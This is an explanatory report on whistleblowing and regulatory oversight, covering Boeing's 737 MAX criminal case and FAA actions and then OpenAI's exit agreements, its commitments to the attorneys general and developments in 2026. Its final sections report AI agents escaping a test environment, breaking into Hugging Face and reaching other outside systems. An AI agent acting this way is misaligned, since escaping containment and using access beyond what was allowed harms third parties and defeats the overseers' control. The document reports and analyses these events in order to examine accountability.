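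Prosecutors based the penalty on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, which the company put at $243.6 million. The sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that sum, and prosecutors chose the minimum, so the penalty only took back the saving. A fine of that size would not by itself deter a company that thought it might escape detection, though the compensation and the grounding cost Boeing much more. Boeing also agreed in September 2022 to pay $200 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission case, according to Compliance Week.

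Boeing promised to run a compliance programme that would prevent and detect fraud against regulators and airlines. The programme had to include an effective internal reporting system, confidential where possible, and protection for the people who used it. If the company learned of evidence or an allegation of such fraud, it had to tell prosecutors promptly. When the agreement expired, Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify that the company had passed on all such evidence and allegations, including reports from the whistleblower channel.

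These terms could have made internal reporting unusually powerful, because an employee who told Boeing that someone had deceived the FAA would also be informing prosecutors, if the company kept its word. But the terms covered fraud and breaches of the company's compliance code, not safety in general. They fairly clearly covered a mechanic's report of a false entry in a build record, but might not have covered a report of a badly designed part.

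Nobody outside the company had the job of checking whether the system worked. Prosecutors decided against an independent monitor, partly because they thought that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Boeing tested its own programme, met prosecutors at least once a quarter and sent them confidential reports. At Millstone, by contrast, an outside firm had examined internal reporting and sent its findings directly to the regulator.

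In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that relatives of the dead were crime victims and that the Justice Department had violated their right to be consulted. But in early 2023 he refused their request to add a monitor to the deal because he did not think he had the power to change it.

Unlike the Rocky Flats plea, the agreement left prosecutors free to charge individuals. They charged one, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

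### What the insiders reported

John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 assembly plant in North Charleston, South Carolina. He complained to the Labor Department in January 2017 that the company had retaliated against him for raising safety problems, and he went to the press in 2019. He said workers had left sharp metal slivers near flight-control wiring and fitted faulty parts taken from scrap, and that some emergency oxygen bottles did not work. Boeing denied retaliating against him and disputed his account of the plant.

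The FAA confirmed part of what he reported. In 2017 it found that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 parts that did not meet specifications, and it required the company to clear metal slivers from 787s before delivery. Boeing acknowledged that some oxygen bottles had failed, blamed the supplier and said it had kept them off its aircraft.

All this happened before the 2021 agreement, but prosecutors did not mention it in that document. Their account of Boeing's history included a 2015 FAA settlement over safety and quality, and they limited the new case to what two pilots had concealed about MCAS. Barnett's retaliation case was still open when he died in March 2024 in Charleston, where he had been giving evidence. The coroner ruled his death a suicide.

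Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, came forward after the agreement's term had ended, but he said he had reported the practices internally while it was in force. He alleged that workers forced sections of the 787's fuselage together without properly measuring and filling the gaps between them, which could weaken the structure over many years of flying. By his account, managers responded by moving him to the 777, where he found other problems. His lawyers wrote to the FAA in January 2024, and he spoke publicly that April.

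Boeing called Salehpour's claims about the 787's structure inaccurate and said that extensive testing had found no fatigue. The FAA said it would investigate. Regulators already knew that some gaps exceeded Boeing's specifications, and the company had stopped delivering 787s for more than a year, until August 2022, while it dealt with the gaps and other defects. The existence of the gaps did not prove Salehpour's claim that they were dangerous.

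Many other employees, most of them unknown to the public, used Boeing's internal channels. Their reports appear in the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), which explains why prosecutors thought Boeing had broken its promises. During the agreement, the company received hundreds of internal reports that employees were not following the rules for "stamping" the build record, which is how mechanics and inspectors confirm that they have done each task properly. Boeing relies on those records when it certifies to the FAA that a finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly.

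In April 2024 Boeing told prosecutors that stamps on records at its Charleston plant falsely showed that workers had completed every required step on some aircraft. That month, the head of the 787 programme told staff that an employee had noticed colleagues recording a test they had not performed and had reported it to a manager. The two accounts almost certainly concern the same episode. If so, an internal report reached prosecutors much as intended under the 2021 agreement, although the agreement's three-year term had ended by then.

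### The door plug and the order of events

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug detached from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. A door plug is a panel that fills an emergency exit the airline does not need. Nobody died. Federal accident investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers had opened it at Boeing's factory to repair rivets, and the company could not produce a record of the work.

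The missing record was an example of a problem that Boeing and the FAA already knew about. Company policy required employees to document the removal of any installed part, so that somebody would check it after it was reinstalled. According to the Department of Justice, Boeing received numerous reports during the agreement that employees had broken this rule, and the FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions over it since 2019. None of this had led the FAA to limit production.

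The accident did so within three weeks.

| Date | Action | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2024 | The FAA grounded 171 aircraft with similar door plugs | The accident |
| 12 January 2024 | The FAA announced an audit of 737 MAX production | The accident |
| 24 January 2024 | The FAA barred Boeing from making more than 38 MAX aircraft a month | The accident |
| 28 February 2024 | The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems | The accident, the audit and an expert panel's report |
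| 17 April 2024 | A Senate subcommittee heard Salehpour and other witnesses | Salehpour's disclosure, amid interest in the accident |
| 6 May 2024 | The FAA confirmed an inquiry into inspection records for the 787 | Boeing's report to the FAA, after an employee spoke up |
| 14 May 2024 | Prosecutors declared a breach of the 2021 agreement | Disputed |
| September 2025 | The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million | Violations connected with the accident, and interference with safety officials |

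The FAA had therefore imposed its strictest measures well before Salehpour spoke publicly. His lawyers had contacted the agency about the 787 in January, but the cap and the first audit concerned the 737. His testimony gave Congress and the public a detailed account of another aircraft, and may have made it harder for officials to treat the door plug as an isolated mistake.

The production cap was probably the most expensive of these measures for Boeing, because airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery. The FAA kept the limit at 38 until October 2025, then raised it to 42. The proposed fines were far smaller. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the fines also covered interference with the independence of safety officials. The FAA relies on some Boeing employees to do safety checks on its behalf, and they need to be able to refuse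 approval without pressure from managers who want to deliver a plane.

### The finding of breach

Prosecutors had six months after the agreement expired to decide whether Boeing had kept it. They declared a breach on 14 May 2024. They said the company had not sufficiently extended its anti-fraud programme to manufacturing and quality control, and gave three main examples.

The first was out-of-sequence work. Boeing's instructions set the order in which employees assemble a plane. When someone skips a step or does it badly, others have to correct it later, sometimes by removing installed parts. Between 2021 and 2023, several of Boeing's own risk assessments warned that out-of-sequence work could lead the company to deliver an aircraft that was not airworthy. Prosecutors found that senior executives had prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing this work. The compliance department,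 which was responsible for preventing fraud, took no part in the assessments.

The other two examples were the undocumented removal of parts and the unreliable stamps. Boeing had responded to the stamping reports with training and reminders but had not tested well enough whether they worked. Employees involved in the false stamping at Charleston did not understand the policy.

The Department of Justice also credited Boeing with "considerable steps" to improve its compliance programme. The company suggested in court that it might have grounds to contest the breach. O'Connor wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024) that it was unclear exactly what Boeing had done to break the agreement. He also quoted the families' argument that the accident had "forced" the government to find a breach.

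The timing supports the families. Prosecutors had received Boeing's reports on its own compliance for three years without declaring a breach. Boeing's lawyer acknowledged that the government increased its oversight after the accident. If the door plug had held for two more days, the agreement's term would have ended with no public sign of trouble, and prosecutors would have had much less reason to look for a breach in the following months.

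Prosecutors based their finding of a breach on what Boeing had known, not on the accident, and employees' reports were much of the evidence of that knowledge. The missing bolts might have been one crew's error, but hundreds of reports about stamping showed that the company had been warned repeatedly about its records. The accident gave prosecutors a reason to examine Boeing's factories, and employees had already documented some of what prosecutors found there.

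### A conviction agreed and then abandoned

Fortune (2024) reported that prosecutors then gave Boeing a choice between pleading guilty and standing trial. The two sides announced an agreement in principle on a guilty plea on 7 July 2024, exactly six months after the original deal expired. They later replaced the plea with a non-prosecution agreement.

| | Deferred prosecution, 2021 | Plea agreement, 2024 | Non-prosecution agreement, 2025 |
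|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| New money for families | $500 million | Court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | No fixed sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Outside oversight | None | Independent monitor for three years | Independent consultant during a two-year term |
| Conviction | No | Yes, with three years' probation | No |
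| Result | Broken, according to prosecutors | Judge rejected it | In force; charge dismissed |

The second penalty brought the total to $487.2 million, the legal maximum. The plea agreement would also have given Boeing a felony conviction and a monitor, which prosecutors had thought unnecessary in 2021.

O'Connor rejected the plea agreement on 5 December 2024 because of two problems with its terms for the monitor. The agreement required the government to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion", which the judge took to mean that race would be a factor. The Justice Department insisted that it would select on merit, but he was not persuaded. He also objected that the monitor would answer to the government and not the court. The agreement made hiring a monitor a condition of Boeing's probation but barred the court from also requiring the company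 to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations. He thought the government had failed to ensure Boeing's compliance in three years of overseeing the company.

The judge wanted closer supervision, but his decision led to less. After the change of administration in January 2025, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 May, Boeing would hire a compliance consultant to assess its progress and report to prosecutors. The company still admitted the facts and accepted that they amounted to a crime. Spending since July 2024 counted toward the $455 million, so Boeing may have spent some of it before signing.

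Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Forkner's acquittal showed that this risk was real. But the government had an unusually strong position, because Boeing had promised in 2021 not to dispute the admitted facts if a prosecution went ahead. It had also agreed that prosecutors alone would decide whether it had broken the deal. The Justice Department also argued that Boeing had improved under the closer FAA oversight that began in January 2024, but this is a better reason for dropping the monitor than for dropping the conviction.

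O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. He said that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but he found no legal basis for refusing. His broad power to reject a plea agreement did not extend to prosecutors' decision to drop a charge.

The families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 three judges of the Fifth Circuit unanimously ruled against them. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, describes the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In December 2023 the court had called the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement premature. It now held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had released the government from the agreement, leaving nothing to set aside. It also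 held that prosecutors had met their duty to consult the families about the 2025 agreement by speaking to them on a video call in May 2025.

Cassell called this a "bait-and-switch", and he has a point about the timing, because the court never found a time when it could grant a remedy. But he does not speak for all the relatives. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it. The Fifth Circuit later refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

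The finding of breach therefore cost Boeing about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and required spending beyond the 2021 terms. Employees' evidence contributed to that increase, but it could not secure a trial or a conviction because both types of agreement left the decision to prosecute with the Justice Department, which changed its mind.

### What the expert panel found about speaking up

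Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture in a 2020 law passed after the MAX crashes. The FAA appointed the panel in early 2023, with members from NASA, airlines, manufacturers, unions and universities. The panel began work a year before the door-plug accident, which it did not investigate. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted surveys and interviewed over 250 people, then reported on 26 February 2024.

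The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Employees at several sites questioned whether they could speak openly through Boeing's reporting systems without retaliation. Boeing's written procedures for reporting hazards were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees.

The panel paid particular attention to the Boeing employees who carry out checks for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their management to make it harder for other managers to punish them. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found that retaliation was still possible, especially through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs, so an engineer might still expect to lose money for refusing approval.

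Interviews and surveys of this kind show that employees feared retaliation but don't measure how often it happened. They are still good evidence about a reporting system, because people who expect punishment will keep quiet even if their fear is unjustified. The panel also had no stake in the criminal case, unlike the families' lawyers, Boeing or the prosecutors.

The panel's findings bear directly on Boeing's promise, in the 2021 agreement, to protect people who reported fraud internally. Less than three months after the panel reported, prosecutors listed the provisions Boeing had broken, but did not include that one. They used employees' reports to show that the company had failed to control false records, but made no case about how it had treated those employees. The panel's findings and the promise overlap only partly, because the panel looked at safety reports and the agreement dealt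 with fraud. Even so, while the agreement was in force, an independent monitor with access to the workforce might have examined whether employees trusted the reporting system.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation also has the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which offers pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others limited immunity from penalties in exchange for information about hazards and their own mistakes.

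The reporting programme grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up the programme in 1975. Crews were reluctant to confess errors to their regulator, so in 1976 the FAA handed the operation to NASA, which cannot punish anyone.

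A person who sees a hazard or makes a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts read it and may call the person for details. They remove the name and return the identifying part of the form, date-stamped, as proof of filing. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and adds the anonymous report to a public database. FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, which the scheme does not cover.

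The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller's records. It can then find that the person broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person meets several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
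- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA gives up little under this arrangement, because without the promise of immunity it would never have heard of many of these errors and could not have punished them. In the model of bargaining used for settlements, information serves mainly to raise the penalty. Here the regulator gives up the penalty to get the information earlier, ideally before anyone is hurt.

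Reporting under the scheme is voluntary, so the number of reports does not show how common a hazard is. The immunity covers FAA penalties but not retaliation by an employer, so it would not have helped Barnett or Salehpour keep their positions. It also does not protect deliberate wrongdoing, such as knowingly stamping a test as complete when nobody performed it.

Anonymity also makes the reports much less useful for enforcement. Prosecutors could cite the stamping reports against Boeing because the company had received them and could not deny knowing about the problem. An anonymous report to NASA can warn the whole industry about a hazard, but it is poor evidence that a particular company knew about it and failed to act.

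## OpenAI, 2024–2025: exit agreements and the attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm and paid its employees partly in equity. In 2024 no federal agency licensed AI models, so an employee who thought a model was dangerous had no regulator like the NRC or the FAA to report it to.

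Employees who left OpenAI risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped that threat in May 2024, within a week of a news report about it. In October 2025 it accepted safety conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had spent more than a year reviewing its plan to restructure. Publicity worked much faster, but the attorneys general got commitments about how OpenAI makes safety decisions, and California can enforce its agreement in court. California's agreement contains no protections for employees who report hazards.

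### The exit agreements

Equity vests when an employee has worked long enough to own it, and people who leave a company normally keep what has vested. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

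These terms went well beyond confidentiality, because a non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism that reveals nothing private. A former employee who had signed could not safely have said in public that OpenAI was taking too many risks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), his refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, and the company backed down because of the media coverage.

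The day after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause, and that staff had been revising the exit papers for about a month. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel theirs, and released them from their promises not to disparage the company unless it had made the same promise to them.

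If Altman was right about the revision, people leaving later in 2024 might have received better terms even without publicity. But new paperwork would not have helped those who had already signed, and OpenAI released them only after the story appeared. The fact that nobody had lost equity is also a weak defence, because the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

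On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

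- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
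- They would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that executives worry about giving staff freedom to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The letter's signatories partly addressed this worry by accepting that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first.

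OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline for employees. The second request, however, required a way to report to a regulator or an independent organisation, which a hotline run for the company does not provide. OpenAI had already met much of the first request by dropping its non-disparagement clause.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. They said the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, contained a non-disparagement clause with no exception for reports to the SEC, and required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer.

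The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the Commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by using or threatening to use a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' permission. The Commission did not know of anyone the warning had silenced.

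The rule also covers privately held companies, which included OpenAI. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. Such penalties are trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but a Commission order can also require a company to rewrite its contracts.

The outcome of the OpenAI complaint is unclear, because the Commission investigates in confidence and can close a matter without announcing it. Even a successful case would have protected only some warnings, because the rule concerns breaches of securities law. An employee who told the Commission that OpenAI had misled investors about safety would probably be protected, but one who warned only that a model was dangerous might not be.

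### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said that he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

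He said the leak OpenAI cited was a document about preparing for more advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. He described this as normal practice, and said the company told him the earlier memo was a major reason it had dismissed him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure and disputed his description of its security. It said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

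Both sides could be partly right, since a company may dismiss someone for a real breach that it would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. Under a rule like the Energy Department's for its contractors, OpenAI might have had to prove that it would have dismissed Aschenbrenner even without his warning. No such rule clearly protected the warning, so OpenAI never had to prove this. A similar dispute arose in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while they said it was punishing them for speaking up about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

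### The reporting policy

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer found the policy quite general, with little detail on how the company would protect people who used it. Most of OpenAI's staff work "at will", so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a dismissed employee could lose valuable future payouts.

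Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. At Millstone, by contrast, the NRC required an outside overseer with access to employees, and a separate board reviewed proposed punishments before they took effect. OpenAI had not committed to publishing how many reports it receives or what happens to them, so outsiders cannot tell whether employees use the channel or get problems fixed through it.

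### What the attorneys general negotiated

State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave two of them influence over OpenAI that no AI regulator had. OpenAI registered its nonprofit in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 after learning that OpenAI planned to restructure, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

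In April 2025 former OpenAI employees joined Nobel laureates, lawyers and others in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI announced the next month that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. It is impossible to say how much the former employees' public arguments and the attorneys general's engagement each contributed to the decision.

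Under the revised plan, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms on safety and oversight:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
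- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
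- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- OpenAI must continue measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the open letter, counted 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

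Some of the terms are weaker than they look. OpenAI can change the committee's authority if it tells the attorney general in advance. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board can give up. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of the state, but the agreement sets no deadline for reporting a safety incident.

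None of the four requests in the "Right to Warn" letter appears in the agreement. Bonta could have asked OpenAI to give employees a channel to the safety committee, or to protect employees who contacted his office. Either would have helped him check whether OpenAI was keeping its other promises.

### Who can enforce the conditions

California's agreement is a contract between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, and both must consent in writing to end it. Either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement is therefore closer to a compliance agreement than to a consent decree. It sets no penalties and appoints no independent monitor, though the attorney general's office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes. Its terms apply only to the two parties, so former employees appear to have no right to enforce it.

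An employee might still give Bonta grounds to reopen the matter by showing that OpenAI had withheld a material fact. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he stated that he was relying only on what it had told him.

Delaware's commitments are similar, and Jennings made them a condition of her decision not to object. She can also rely on her general authority to protect the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

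| | Publicity in 2024 | Agreements in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Six days from the first report to the release of former employees | Just over a year from the start of Delaware's review |
| What OpenAI conceded | Departing employees keep vested equity and can criticise the company | The nonprofit keeps control, and its committee can halt a model's release |
| Who can act if OpenAI goes back on its word | Former employees, who can cite its written release | The attorneys general |
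| Fine | None | None |
| What the public learned | The terms of the exit papers | The terms of the agreement, though OpenAI's briefings to officials are private |

OpenAI's 2024 concession was easy to make because the company only had to stop enforcing a clause in its exit agreements. It was also easy to check, since anyone leaving could see whether the clause was still there. But the announcement did not bind OpenAI to offer the same terms to people who left later, although California has since restricted such contracts by law. The company's 2025 promises are much harder to check because they concern how directors weigh safety against profit in private meetings.

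The attorneys general also had most of their bargaining power before they approved the restructuring. They approved it based on OpenAI's promises about the future, whereas the NRC kept Millstone's reactors shut until the operator had shown that its new programme worked.

### Signs of compliance in 2026

The best evidence that the safety committee has used its powers is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter said the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases and had caused others by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. He did not say which risks prompted the delays, so it is hard to judge how demanding the committee has been.

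The coalition also checked the commitments one by one in September 2026.

| Coalition's assessment | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

"Presumed" generally means that the coalition found no public sign of a breach, so for eight of the 20 commitments it largely took OpenAI's word. The coalition is also a critic of the company. Tyler Whitmer, who signed the assessment, is one of the lawyers behind the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against OpenAI and four other AI developers.

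One of the commitments not yet due was to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met it by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site. The site calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. But the agreement required only one more separate director, and Christiano's background is directly relevant to the job.

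The three commitments marked as potentially noncompliant concern the duty to put the mission first on safety, the resources the company must give the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the company. The safety committee consists of part-time board members, who could easily struggle to follow the work of a company that trains and tests models continuously.

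Doubts about the first of those commitments grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes several earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later.

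These decisions are poor evidence that OpenAI put safety first, but they do not prove that it breached the agreement. The agreement governs what directors consider, and the public does not know whether any director or the safety committee heard about the warnings. Kolter is entitled to the information the company's board receives, so a problem that managers keep from the board may not reach him either. An anonymous channel to the board, which the "Right to Warn" letter had requested two years earlier, could have let employees bypass those managers.

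Critics also point to changes in OpenAI's safety teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now reported to its head of safety. Either way, the California agreement does not require the company to keep any particular team, and it does not mention the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release.

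Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging*. He did not sue for breach of the agreement, and its lack of penalties may be one reason he used other laws. He is seeking court-ordered changes, forfeited profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. No court has ruled on his claims.

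The suit also suggests that the agreement did not give Bonta the information he needed. The agreement requires OpenAI to make senior executives available to meet his office every quarter and to provide timely information about its operations. Yet he had to issue subpoenas after the Hugging Face attack, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering them with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to share information.

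## AI companies in 2026: resignations, dismissals and official inquiries

In mid-2026, AI agents that companies were testing reached computer systems outside the tests. The best-known case was the July attack on Hugging Face, over which California later sued OpenAI. More than a thousand AI company employees then called for slower development, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and issued a public warning, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

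Executives and legislators responded to the warnings within days, but as of late November the warnings do not appear to have led to a penalty or a binding legal duty for any AI company. They led mainly to voluntary promises, the most useful of which was to let outside evaluators into the companies.

### Who revealed the incidents

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, says that Hugging Face, the victim, announced the July breach and that OpenAI disclosed its own part only afterwards. OpenAI then let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examine some of its internal records. Their report revealed the scale of the attack.

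Outside investigators found another incident, involving a German-language wiki, after OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Altman said in response to criticism of such delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Anthropic, Google and Meta later reported incidents of their own, according to Common Dreams, and OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and notified the organisations affected.

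None of these accounts credits an employee with revealing an incident first. That is not very surprising, because when an agent enters someone else's system, the victim may notice. At Hanford and Boeing, by contrast, few outsiders could have seen an unfavourable study or a false entry in a build record. AI companies have hidden problems too, such as how a model behaves before release, and insiders are much more likely to be the first source for those.

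### The July letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

After the Hugging Face attack, staff from the leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who coined the term, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed. Zvi quotes her guess in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier AI companies, which would mean roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total.

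Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial growth ahead of safety. Coxon had worked at both companies on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He had moved to Anthropic in May, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered a safety job there, but decided that even that job "felt like being complicit in the race".

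In his resignation post he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He made public how worried many of his colleagues were, but did not reveal a secret document or an unknown incident. The Irish Times reported that one Anthropic employee wrote to others, "Jacob took the group chat public." Several researchers then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

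The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that the post drew more than 100 million views within days, and credited it with getting three senators who disagreed about AI to back the same bill. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call.

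The July letter had more than a thousand signatures but had not drawn this kind of support from executives. Events other than the resignation may also have prompted that support. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, and Coxon himself said it had alarmed him. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) links Amodei's essay to Hubinger's statement instead. The letter, the report and the public statements came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

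The executives also conceded less than the headlines suggested. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, which does not commit it to act unless they do. The Irish Times found that companies feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed on a pause among themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Chinese competitors were close behind. President Trump called the proposals for a slowdown a "hoax".

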